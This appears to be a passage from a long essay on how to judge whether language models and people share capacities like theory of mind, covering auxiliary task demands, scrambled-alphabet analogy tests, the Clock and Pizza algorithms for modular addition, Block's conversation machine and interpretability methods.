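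People were right 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The table shows average results for eight of the eleven kinds of problem. The last column gives the log-odds that Gemma 4 12B, the model that best matched people, assigned to the correct answer over the wrong one. A negative number means the model tended to give the wrong answer a higher probability.

| Kind of problem | People's accuracy | Gemma's log-odds |
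|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object's state | 92% | 15.7 |
| An action does not change its state | 79% | 2.7 |
| An action changes an object's position | 88% | 12.0 |
| An action does not change its position | 70% | −1.0 |
| In front of or behind something distant, such as a city | 75% | 4.5 |
| In front of or behind something nearby, such as a painting | 67% | 1.3 |
| North or south of something distant | 64% | −2.5 |
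| North or south of something nearby | 58% | −7.3 |

The correlation between people's accuracy and Gemma's log-odds was 0.89 when each kind of problem was divided into questions about causes and questions about outcomes. The correlation was weaker across individual problems, but still stronger than word frequencies or a small language model's predictions could explain.

Changing one word could make a large difference to people's answers. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder. When stew was on the table instead, fewer than 1% said that it would get colder. Models were also sensitive to such changes, and Gemma was even more sensitive than people.

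These errors were more than lapses of attention. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group (70 people according to their results section, 49 according to their methods) and showed them the problems they had got wrong again. People tended to repeat their mistakes and wrote justifications for them. Their accuracy on the first and second showings correlated at 0.60.

But some of the mistakes may be reasonable readings of the story. Writers seldom mention a stove for no reason, so someone who reads that Ali turned it on may assume Ali is heating the stew. People heat stew on stoves more often than they heat coffee, which would explain why the assumption is stronger for stew. This resembles the reply to Fabricius that children misread the purpose of an odd question. If so, people are still using what they know about stew and stoves, but their answers are weaker evidence that they reason badly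 about causes.

### What the interventions add

Similar mistakes can have different causes, so Studdiford and Lupyan also looked inside the models. They studied attention heads (sometimes called "neurons" in the paper), which carry information from one part of the text to another. They made two kinds of change to each problem. One changed a relation that determines the answer, such as replacing "north" with "south". The other changed a detail that should not matter, such as replacing a painting with a mountain.

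They then took the activity of one head on a changed problem, inserted it while the model was processing the original, and measured the effect on the answer. They called a head content-sensitive if changes of detail had more effect than changes of relation, and abstraction-sensitive if the reverse was true. Gemma had both kinds, so it represented the abstract structure of the problems to some extent.

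Switching off the most content-sensitive heads quickly reduced the correlation between the model's answers and people's accuracy. Switching off the most abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than switching off heads at random. The overall difference between content-sensitive heads and the others also held across 15 models and in new problems that differed only in an irrelevant detail. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models resemble people because the models match patterns, and that everyday human reasoning probably depends heavily on pattern matching too.

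The experiment supports the claim about models better than the claim about people. It intervened only on models, which learned from text by people and so could have picked up human associations without sharing the process that produced them. Switching off the content-sensitive heads also made the models less accurate, so some of their lost resemblance to people may reflect general damage. These heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can affect all later layers, and the random heads used for comparison were not matched for layer.

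The strongest models matched people less closely than Gemma did. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, well above the human average, and they avoided many mistakes that people often made. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that the stronger models use better patterns rather than more abstract ones, but they did not examine these models' internal activity, and the experiment does not test this explanation.

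### One standard for people and models

A language model that fails when a word in a problem is changed should be judged by the same standard as a person who makes a similar mistake. Critics often argue that if a trivial change produces a wrong answer, the model was never really reasoning. By that standard, people who can check the ages of drinkers but not the numbers on cards do not really reason either. Few critics would accept this. They would say that people can reason but don't always do so, and Studdiford and Lupyan note that someone who makes one of these mistakes can also step back and recognise it. Strachan and colleagues' finding that people fail on half of the altered false-belief stories also supports applying the same standard to both.

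The same standard can lead to different verdicts on people and models. For any subject, we should ask how likely it would be to pass without the capacity, and the answer depends on what else we know about the subject. It is reasonable to suspect that a model, but not a four-year-old, has trained on a published test. However, requiring true-belief controls for models while ignoring children's results on the same controls would be a double standard.

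The evidence that people reason about beliefs also extends well beyond false-belief tasks. Adults routinely explain one another's behaviour in terms of beliefs, and they tell lies, keep secrets and correct misunderstandings. A language model's success on a written story does not weaken that evidence. Kosinski's question therefore casts much less doubt on whether people have theory of mind than on whether a particular test measures it.

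According to a 2021 commentary in Monograph Matters, false-belief tasks have had a "methodological monopoly" for forty years, despite repeated calls not to rely on a single test. Trott and colleagues say that people who do well on one theory-of-mind test often do no better than others on a different one. A child's pass on the standard Maxi story may therefore be poor evidence that the child understands false beliefs, even though people in general clearly come to understand them.

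Language models can help improve the tests by revealing rules that nobody had thought to control for. If researchers discover such a rule in a model, they can write a story in which the rule gives the wrong answer and test children with it, as Fabricius did by adding a third hiding place.

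## When failing a task does not show that a model lacks the capacity

Infants younger than about nine months don't search for a toy that someone has covered with a cloth. Jean Piaget concluded that they don't understand that hidden objects still exist. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, by Mitchell, recounts that many later psychologists disagreed and suggested that the infants might forget about the toy or be unable to coordinate the movements needed to uncover and grasp it. Infants with either problem could fail Piaget's test even if they understood that hidden objects still exist.

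A language model can also fail a test of something it is able to do. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) argue that people who evaluate models tend to overlook this because of anthropocentric bias, which roughly means judging models by human standards without good reason, and so missing capacities that differ from ours. They describe two forms of the bias. Auxiliary oversight is overlooking factors that can make a model fail a task despite having the capacity. Mechanistic chauvinism is dismissing a model's way of solving a task because people solve it differently.

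In an earlier version, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) defined auxiliary oversight as the assumption that a model's failure on a task always indicates a missing capacity. Few researchers would say this outright, but it is easy to reason as if it were true. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that researchers do so because they reasonably want to avoid the opposite mistake of crediting models with human qualities they lack.

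### How much a failure is worth

The formula for updating the odds after a pass also works after a failure, with the probabilities of passing replaced by the probabilities of failing. Suppose a model is equally likely to have the capacity or lack it. If capable models fail 10% of the time and incapable ones 90%, a failure lowers the probability that the model has the capacity from 50% to 10%. Now suppose the test demands an awkward answer format, so that capable models fail 50% of the time, while incapable ones still fail 90%. A failure then lowers the probability only to 36%.

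In the second case, the failure is still evidence that the model lacks the capacity, but much weaker evidence. To interpret a failure, we therefore need some idea of how often a model that has the capacity fails this test when given it this way.

### Why a capable model might fail

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three reasons a model can fail a task despite having the capacity it is meant to test. The most familiar is an auxiliary demand, which is something the task requires besides that capacity. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, use an arithmetic test to show how such a demand differs from difficulty. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, whereas word problems add a demand for reading even if the arithmetic stays the same.

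A model may also fail a task because it can do only a limited amount of computation before it answers. A student who can't solve a problem in her head may be able to solve it with pen and paper. Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and theoretical work shows that a transformer cannot solve many step-by-step problems if it has to answer immediately. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more computation.

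Some experimental models can do extra computation without writing anything. One of them, Huginn-0125, repeats an internal processing step as many times as the experimenter chooses. Millière and Rathkopf describe how it filled in the blank in a sentence about someone who was making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few repetitions, the model ranked "jars" above "glow sticks", but after more it ranked "glow sticks" higher, which is correct. Its parameters and the question stayed the same throughout.

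The remaining cause is interference, in which a model has a mechanism that solves the task but another process disrupts it. The evidence comes from models trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. These models first memorised the answers in their training examples and later developed a general method. For a time they had both, and the memorised answers worsened their performance on new sums. Because these models were trained on a single kind of arithmetic problem, they show that interference is possible but give little evidence of how often it affects a chatbot.

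Whether these cases involve a capacity depends on which conditions we count as suitable. It seems fair to say that a student who needs paper can do long division, but it is less clear that a model can do modular addition while memorised answers still determine its output. A business that runs a model on a small computation budget needs to know how the model performs on that budget, regardless of what it could do with a larger one.

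### Asking about a sentence and measuring its probability

Hu and Frank tested whether auxiliary demands make models look less capable than they are. In one of their experiments, models had to tell a grammatical sentence, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair", from a nearly identical ungrammatical one, "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the more demanding method, the experimenters asked the model which sentence was more grammatically correct and told it to answer 1 or 2. In the less demanding method, they measured the probability the model gave each sentence, without asking it a question, and counted the model as correct if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

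The experimenters tested 13 open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, none of them fine-tuned to follow instructions. The models generally did better when the experimenters compared probabilities than when asked the question. Two families, Pythia and OLMo, hardly beat chance on the question, although their probabilities distinguished the sentences much better. Anyone who used only the question would have concluded that these models could not recognise a grammatical sentence.

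The gap between the two methods tended to be smaller in larger models. Hu and Frank found similar patterns when models predicted the last word of a passage and when they completed a grid of digits, either freely or by choosing among given answers. On problems with a tempting wrong answer, the evidence for a shrinking gap was not statistically significant. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training. On the digit grids and word prediction, its ability appeared earlier in training with the less demanding method.

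These results help explain why a capacity can seem to appear at different model sizes on different tests. Developmental psychologists have the same problem when determining the age at which a child acquires a concept, since a child may understand something well before she can explain it.

Millière and Rathkopf agree that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical imposes an auxiliary demand, because the demand lowers performance and because judging sentences explicitly is a different ability from tracking whether they are grammatical. Both reasons are needed, since if the researchers had wanted to know whether a model could mark a student's essay, explicit judgment would have been part of the capacity and the poor scores would have been informative.

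A less demanding test can also be easier to pass without the capacity. A model might give "chair" a higher probability than "chairs" only because "chair" is more common. Hu and Frank limited this problem by using pairs of sentences with nearly the same words and length, but experimenters who remove a demand should always check that they have not introduced a shortcut.

### Giving models the preparation that people had

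Comparisons with people raise a further problem, because the two groups may face different demands on what is supposedly the same test. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Yair Lakretz and colleagues (2021) studied sentences in which one clause sits inside another. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, gives two examples:

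- The keys that the man holds are for his car.
- The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car.

The model has to choose "holds" rather than "hold" to agree with "man". Lakretz and colleagues tested five versions of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa. The models were nearly perfect on the shorter sentences, but did worse than chance when there were three more words between the noun and its verb. People generally do better than the models on the longer sentences.

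Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. He tested two versions of another model, Chinchilla, after giving each a few completed examples. With two examples, the 7-billion-parameter version did at least as well as people, and better than them on more complex sentences. The 70-billion-parameter version did better than people on almost every structure. Both versions improved further with eight examples.

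Lappin reports that two examples gave the models less information than the people had received. So if the models' results don't count because the examples may have taught them the grammar being tested, the human results don't count either. Chinchilla is also larger than GPT-2, so the difference between the two studies may not come from the examples alone. Lampinen's result still removes the support for a general claim that models of this type can't handle such sentences.

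Chinchilla's lead does not show that people have a poor grasp of grammar, either. Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen, whom Lappin cites, point out that a model has perfect access to all the text it is given, while people struggle to hold a long sentence in memory. Memory is the auxiliary demand that makes people lose track of a deeply nested sentence.

### What a fair comparison must match

A fair comparison gives people and models similar help in understanding what the experimenter wants, through instructions, worked examples, practice and feedback. The test conditions should be similar too, including whether subjects can look back at the material, how much working they can do before answering, and whether they must produce an answer or choose one. The experimenter should also treat both groups' failures alike, unlike Trott and colleagues, who excluded people who failed attention checks but kept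 all of GPT-3's answers.

Testing people and models with the same procedure does not guarantee a fair comparison, because a demand that is trivial for people may be hard for a model to meet. If both are asked to reply with a single word, a person can think silently first, but many models can't. The aim is to make the demands about equally easy for both to meet.

Experimenters can check whether a subject failed because of some other demand of the task by testing that demand separately. If a task uses an unfamiliar alphabet, for example, they can ask each subject which letter comes next. A subject who can't answer could not have shown the capacity on the full task. But passing the check does not settle whether the full task was fair, as a long argument about alphabet tasks shows.

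### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

The argument began when *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) reported that GPT-3 matched or surpassed people on most of its tests of reasoning by analogy. One test used letter strings. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people say i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

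In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) wrote versions of the letter-string problems with made-up alphabets, because GPT-3 had seen the real alphabet many times in training. In some versions they moved between 2 and 20 letters to new positions, and in others they replaced the letters with symbols. Each problem showed the new alphabet. For example, if the alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n and x y l k changes to x y l w, then w b f z should change to w b f t.

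On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse as the alphabet became less familiar, and worst with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people were right 75% of the time, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. With one added complication, such as a longer string, people's accuracy fell to 36% and GPT-4's to 27%. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' reasoning was much less robust than people's.

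They had also checked whether the models understood the new alphabets. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly, and it named the previous letter correctly at least 97% of the time. GPT-3 was less reliable, naming the next letter correctly in 82% of cases where one of the letters had moved.

### The reply about counting

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) attributed the failures to an auxiliary demand. They argued that solving these problems requires counting to find each letter's position in the new alphabet, and language models are known to count badly. They let GPT-4 write and run code, which it often used to look up positions without being told to. They also included harder problems in which the letter moves two places, so that x y l k becomes x y l b.

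GPT-4 did about as well as people with code and significantly worse without it. From the error counts that Webb and colleagues report, it solved 40 of 60 one-place problems and 30 of 60 two-place problems with code. Its performance with code was nearly the same in a newly scrambled alphabet, so it was not recalling published problems.

When the task was to extend a string by a letter two places on, GPT-4 got 9 of 10 problems wrong. In those nine, it assumed the gap was one place and did not run code to measure it, but it did run code on the problem it got right. This pattern seemed to fit the counting explanation especially well. However, noticing that the gap has changed is part of working out the analogy, so these mistakes could also be failures of the capacity being tested.

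Lewis and Mitchell deny that the problems require counting. They say a solver only has to understand what it means for one letter to follow another in the alphabet provided, which is the general idea they wanted to test. They also object that the code replaces an unfamiliar sequence of letters with a familiar sequence of numbers. For example, the change from x y l k to x y l w becomes a change from 1 2 3 4 to 1 2 3 5. GPT-4 with code did worse at sorting letters and repairing faulty sequences, where this translation helps less.

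Millière and Rathkopf side more with Webb and colleagues. They say that people also have to keep track of how many steps to take along the alphabet, but that this is easy for people because they can look back at the alphabet. This argument is more convincing for the two-place problems than for the one-place ones, since GPT-4 could name the next letter almost perfectly.

Webb and colleagues' experiment also changed how much GPT-4 could reason before answering. Without code, GPT-4 was instructed to give only its answer. With code, it could reason at length, and usually did. Some or all of the improvement might therefore come from the extra computation. That would still be an auxiliary explanation of the failure, but one that doesn't depend on counting. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning without running code would help to separate the two explanations.

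Counting can't explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results, from a test in which people and GPT-4 filled in the missing entry in a grid of digits. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap from the bottom right corner to other positions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could say where the gap was, and replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected its accuracy. It may have learned a procedure that works only when the gap comes last, or it may have needed more computation than a brief answer allowed.

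Some of the apparent failures may not be mistakes, because these problems can have more than one defensible answer. Suppose x k l y w changes to x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters, so h r q a j should become j r q a h. But the first change also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives h a q r j. Of GPT-4's 50 errors with code, 23 (46%) followed a valid alternative rule like this, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

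### How newer models do

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave Webb and colleagues' scrambled-alphabet problems to five recent models. Each model answered 600 problems of each kind.

| | One place | Two places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
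| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Every model except GLM-5.3 did better on the two-place problems than the people in Webb and colleagues' experiment, who averaged 51.5%. With reasoning effort set to low, GPT-5.4 solved 89.3% of the one-place problems, so whether it solved about a tenth of them depended on a setting unrelated to what it learned in training.

The weaker models' scores are hard to interpret. Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3% of the two-place problems that involved repairing a faulty sequence. GPT-4's errors on this type of problem had often followed a valid alternative rule, but Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer. Without an analysis of Qwen's errors, we can't tell whether it failed to find a rule or found a valid one that was marked wrong.

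GPT-5.4's result refutes the claim that no language model can solve analogies in a scrambled alphabet. It is weaker evidence about how models solve them, because Long and colleagues used only one alphabet, which had been public since 2023, and do not report whether the models could run code. The result does not settle the argument about GPT-4, since a newer model may have a capacity that the older one lacked.

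### When an auxiliary explanation is an excuse

Someone determined to defend a model can blame any failure on an auxiliary demand of the task. If the model fails again without that demand, they can name another. This kind of explanation would fit any result, as would attributing every success to some unspecified pattern in the training text.

In the calculation above, the awkward format mattered because it raised capable models' failure rate from 10% to 50%. Anyone defending a model with the higher figure needs evidence for it other than the failure it is meant to explain. One source is a task that involves the demand but not the capacity. Models' known trouble with counting is evidence of this kind, and it made Webb and colleagues' reply somewhat plausible before they ran their experiment.

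The evidence is stronger if the model succeeds once the demand is removed, and if similar changes that leave the demand in place help less. Pi and colleagues used such controls when they investigated why GPT-4 failed with transparent containers. If Hu and Frank's explanation is right, the same demand should also lower the performance of less capable models more, and in most of their tests it did.

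A model's wrong answer sometimes contains evidence that it has the capacity. When Mitchell's group gave models the ConceptARC puzzles as pictures, the models did badly, but sometimes they stated the intended rule and then produced the wrong grid because of a visual problem, such as misjudging the grid's size. Mitchell counts these as failures of performance. Millière and Rathkopf say the most direct check is to look inside the model for the process that caused the failure.

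If an experimenter revises a test that a model has failed, the new version must still require the capacity. Suppose that a model's failure in an awkward format leaves a 36% chance that it is capable. The experimenter fixes the format, so that capable models now pass 90% of the time and incapable ones 10%. If the model passes, the probability that it is capable rises to 83%. But if the new version also reveals so much of the answer that incapable models pass 60% of the time, a pass raises the probability only to 45%.

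The defender also has to accept the result if the model fails again after the format is fixed without giving away the answer. This second failure lowers the probability that the model has the capacity from 36% to about 6%, assuming the two failures are independent among models that have the capacity and among models that lack it. Blaming another task demand would then require evidence that it, too, often makes models with the capacity fail.

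## Whether a capacity means the same answers or the same computation

A language model could pass the Maxi story and every altered version that researchers can devise, yet still reach its answers by a method that no person uses. Whether its score is valid evidence of theory of mind depends on what we mean by "having" theory of mind. Hu and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement about models comes from leaving this unclear.

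### Three meanings of "having" theory of mind

When people see what someone does, they infer what that person thinks or wants. Hu and colleagues distinguish three claims that a researcher might be making about a model that does the same:

1. The model gives the answers that people give.
2. It reaches those answers by the same kind of computation.
3. It uses the same computation, and that computation works like a theory. It contains a general account of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and it works backwards from an action to the beliefs and desires that probably caused it.

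The third claim depends on how people work out what others are thinking, which is unsettled. Some psychologists think we reason from a theory of this kind. Others think we imagine ourselves making the other person's decision, or that we link visible features of behaviour directly to mental states. If either of the other accounts is right, nothing can satisfy the third definition, which requires a computation that is both theory-like and the same as ours.

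According to Hu and colleagues, researchers who say that models have theory of mind mostly rely on the first meaning, citing evidence that models answer as people do. Researchers who deny it mostly use altered stories to argue that models don't compute their answers as people do. Both sides could be right because they use different meanings, but that difference explains only part of the dispute. If people get an altered story right and a model gets it wrong, their answers differ too, so the two sides may simply disagree about which stories should count.

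A test can be valid for claims about a model's answers but not for claims about its computation. Kosinski's 40 tasks, with their controls, are fairly good evidence of whether a model correctly answers questions about a certain type of story. They are much weaker evidence that it uses the same computation as people, because a different computation could produce the same answers.

### Block's conversation machine

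In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that makes it hard to accept the simpler view that answers alone define a capacity. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's replies all make sense. When you type a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After you reply, it does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

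If the programmers have done their job, the machine can reply sensibly to anything you type. Yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking when they composed its replies. He compares this to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of how well he plays chess.

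One objection is that nobody could build the machine. By a rough estimate that Block discusses, it would have to store about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, which fails if an unintelligent machine could satisfy it even in principle.

No real system could store a table of that many conversations, so one that replies sensibly through long, unpredictable conversations must be doing something other than looking up its replies. Answers can therefore be good evidence of a capacity without defining it. A short test gives weaker evidence, because a table with 192 entries could answer all of Trott and colleagues' false-belief passages correctly.

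Block claims only that some ways of producing sensible behaviour don't count as intelligence. He doesn't say exactly which, but suggests that the table lacks a "richness" that may come from applying general principles of learning and problem-solving. He thinks a system can be intelligent without working as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychological mechanisms turn out to be very different from ours, and thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent.

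### Methods that people don't use

Millière and Rathkopf propose that a system is competent if its computations are general and flexible, whether or not they resemble ours. By this standard, a model that has learned a general procedure for addition is competent even if no person adds that way, while a model that looks up memorised sums is not, because it can't handle a new sum. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a procedure because it differs from ours.

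They consider the objection that human thought should be the standard because it is our only undisputed example of thinking with language, and because models learn from human text. They accept human thought as a place to start looking, but not as a requirement. If a capacity by definition had to be carried out by a brain, no computer could have it, whatever experiments found. They therefore want to compare algorithms, regardless of the physical material that runs them.

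This reply works against a definition that requires a brain, but not against one that requires the human algorithm. A computer could run that algorithm, so researchers could still investigate whether a given model does. An argument against requiring the human algorithm has to rely on examples like addition, where the requirement seems arbitrary.

Comparisons with people can also go wrong because we overestimate people. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for defining a capacity by the human way of doing something while exaggerating how well people do it. For example, critics complained that neural networks need millions of examples to learn what people learn from one. Buckner replies that an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles, and that the brain later replays such experiences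 during sleep. He suggests that this might fairly count as tens of thousands of examples. The figure is rough because it is unclear which views and replays should count separately, but "one example" is clearly too low. Someone who assumes that people pass every false-belief story by carefully working out a character's beliefs may also be overestimating people.

### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition, the clock arithmetic in which 9 + 5 = 2, shows that a network can give the same answers as a person without doing the same computation. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to do this on a "clock" with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. The networks trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. They memorised those sums first, and after about 10,000 passes through the training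 data they got nearly all the others right too.

The researchers then worked out how a trained network did it. The network treats each number as an angle, like the position of an hour hand. It stores the cosine and sine of the angle, which give the position of the hand's tip, and combines them using two identities from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

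Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w is the angle between one hour and the next. On an ordinary clock w is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The first line gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The angle with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 is 60°, which is two o'clock.

To choose its answer, the network scores every candidate c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for the others. With 113 hours on the clock, the closest wrong candidates score 0.998, so the network uses five values of w. With one of them, each hour moves the hand 14/113 of the way round. A wrong candidate that is close to the right answer for one value is usually far from it for others, so the correct answer stands out when the network adds the scores. When the researchers removed these five values from the network's calculations,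 it did no better than chance. Removing all the other values slightly improved its performance.

At school, people learn to add the numbers and subtract 12 if the result is too large. For example, 9 + 5 = 14, and 14 − 12 = 2. The table compares the two methods with a complete list of memorised sums and shows whether a system using each would count as having the capacity under three definitions.

| Method | Capacity means the right answers | Capacity means the human computation | Capacity means a general computation |
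|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised list of every sum | Yes | No | No |
| Angles | Yes | No | Yes |
| Add, then subtract 12 if necessary | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The middle column assumes that people use the school method. But many of us just remember that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, and Hu and colleagues note that people may sometimes use a lookup table for multiplication too.

The meaning of a good score depends on which sums are in the test. A network could do well on the sums from its training by memorising them, using angles or using the school method, so those sums could not distinguish the methods. The other 70% can show that a network has not just memorised its training sums, because a network that only memorised them would have to guess the rest and would be right about once in 113 attempts. But even a perfect score on those new sums would not show whether the network used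 angles or the school method, so it would be good evidence of a general computation but no evidence of a specifically human one.

### When two computations count as the same

Similar networks can also learn different methods. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method above the Clock and describe another, the Pizza. A Pizza network finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle and works out the answer from the direction of that point. This fails when the numbers are opposite each other. On a clock, the point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8, even though 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10.

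The network compensates by running several copies of the method with the numbers spaced differently, so that numbers opposite each other in one copy are not opposite in another. In one network, a single copy was right 32.8% of the time, and three together were right 91.4%. A method with systematic gaps can therefore be part of a much more reliable system.

Whether the Clock and the Pizza are the same computation depends on how much detail we include in describing them. They combine the two positions differently, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) identifies a more abstract algorithm that both share. At an even more abstract level, the school method also resembles the Clock, since subtracting 12 has the same effect as ignoring a full turn of the hand. A claim that a model reasons about beliefs "as people do" is ambiguous in the same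 way until someone specifies which steps must match.

### How general is general enough

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied can add only the numbers from 0 to 112, on a 113-hour clock. Someone who knows the school method can apply it to the days of the week or to a clock of any size. We can reasonably say that the network can add on a 113-hour clock, but saying that it can do modular addition suggests a much wider ability.

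A complete lookup table would cover the same 12,769 sums as the network, so range alone doesn't distinguish them. Millière and Rathkopf's objection that a table can't handle new cases doesn't apply here, because there would be none left. The two must differ in how they produce their answers. The table needs a separate entry for each sum, while the network applies the same steps to all of them, which is why it could learn them from 30% of the examples.

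A system may use a single procedure for every case and still lack the capacity. Block imagines a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the movement of every particle in your body. It solves the same equations whatever the conversation is about, so its method is extremely general. Block thinks it would not be intelligent, because it would be calculating the paths of particles and not thinking about the conversation. The computer seems to have all your conversational abilities if we apply only Millière and Rathkopf's criterion. A defender of the criterion could accept that result, since Block's verdict is an intuition that not everyone will share.

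If having a capacity required success on every possible input, people would fail too. Most people can apply a conditional rule to drinkers in a bar but not to letters and numbers on cards. As Block points out, nobody could keep up a conversation for 500 years. If we say that people could do so in principle, ignoring death, boredom and limited memory, we should make similar allowances for models when auxiliary demands hinder them.

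A more practical standard is to specify the range of inputs before testing, sample from all of it, and check whether irrelevant changes disrupt the model's answers more than people's. For false beliefs, the range should include characters who learn by phone that an object was moved, or who moved it themselves. A rule based on whether the character left before the move works for all of Trott and colleagues' passages, but not for all of these situations.

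### The case for requiring a human-like process

Some people will object that psychological terms already refer to a particular process. We learned to use "reasoning about beliefs" for something that people do, so perhaps it refers to whatever process people use. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam defended a similar view of words for natural kinds, such as "gold". On their view, a metal that looks just like gold is not gold if it is a different element. Block draws on this idea to explain how something could pass all our usual tests for intelligence without being intelligent, although he denies that differing from people is enough to make something unintelligent.

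The process also matters in practice. When a child passes a false-belief task, we expect her to understand secrets and misunderstandings as well, because we think these depend on the same ability in people. If a model passes in some other way, using the same term for it may lead us to expect things it can't do. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) warns that human-based terms can bring in assumptions, including that researchers should evaluate models on benchmarks meant for people. Hu and colleagues favour studying the computation partly because nobody could test every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible.

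This argument is a good reason to find out how a model works, but a weaker reason to require that it work as humans do. A model that uses a different process could also succeed at tasks that involve secrets and misunderstandings, and researchers can test whether it does.

The comparison with gold also assumes that a psychological term refers to a single kind of process. *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science* (Boyle, 2023) suggests treating human capacities as "investigative kinds", a term from the philosopher Ingo Brigandt. An investigative kind is a group of things that researchers presume belong together before they know what unites them. Researchers may later find one underlying kind, several or none.

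Boyle's example is the term "polar bear", which began as a label for the big white bears of the Arctic. Some brown bears on Alaska's ABC islands descend from both polar bears and brown bears and can breed with either. Geneticists have reason to count them as polar bears, while ecologists, who care about a bear's place in its environment, have reason not to. Neither group is wrong, because each classification helps explain different facts.

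The right definition of a capacity can depend on what the definition is for. Someone studying disorders of human empathy may need a definition that includes its biological basis, while someone studying how empathy evolves in unrelated species needs a broader one. A psychologist who wants to use a language model to study how children reason about beliefs needs the model's computation to resemble the children's. A company that wants a chatbot to keep track of what its customers know needs a method that works reliably in that setting, even if people don't use that method.

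Researchers still can't choose whichever definition gives the answer they want, because on Boyle's account a category has to support better explanations and predictions than the alternatives in its field. Some familiar categories may fail that test. Psychologists still disagree, for example, about whether "insight", suddenly solving a problem after being stuck, is a single process even in people. There is similar uncertainty about theory of mind, so anyone who requires a model to use the human computation has to find out how both people and the model reason about beliefs.

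## Looking inside the model to see how it solves a task

Altered stories can expose only the shortcuts that researchers think to test. If researchers could observe which method a model used, they would not need to rule out the others one by one. Nanda and colleagues did this with a small network that performed only clock arithmetic, and found from its internal activity that it was adding angles. But researchers have explained only parts of how a language model answers a question about beliefs.

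### How information moves through a model

A transformer represents each token by a long list of numbers, called its residual stream. Each layer of the model in turn adds values to the numbers in every token's list. After the last layer, the final token's list determines the probability of each possible next token.

To carry information from one token to another, an attention head computes a query for each token, which roughly represents what information would be useful there, and a key, which represents what the token can offer. The head then gives each earlier token a weight:

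weight of token s for token t ∝ exp(qₜ · kₛ / √d)

Here qₜ is the query of the current token, kₛ is the key of an earlier one, and d is the length of each key. The better the query matches the key, the more weight the head gives the earlier token and the more information it copies from it. After "Maxi will look for his chocolate in the", a head that gives most of its weight to "cupboard" could supply the answer. To explain the answer, we would also need to know why the query matched "cupboard" better than "drawer".

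### Finding information and showing that it is used

Researchers can look for beliefs inside a language model by training a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts some fact about the story from the language model's internal activity. According to the review of earlier research in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), probes can often predict what different characters believe.

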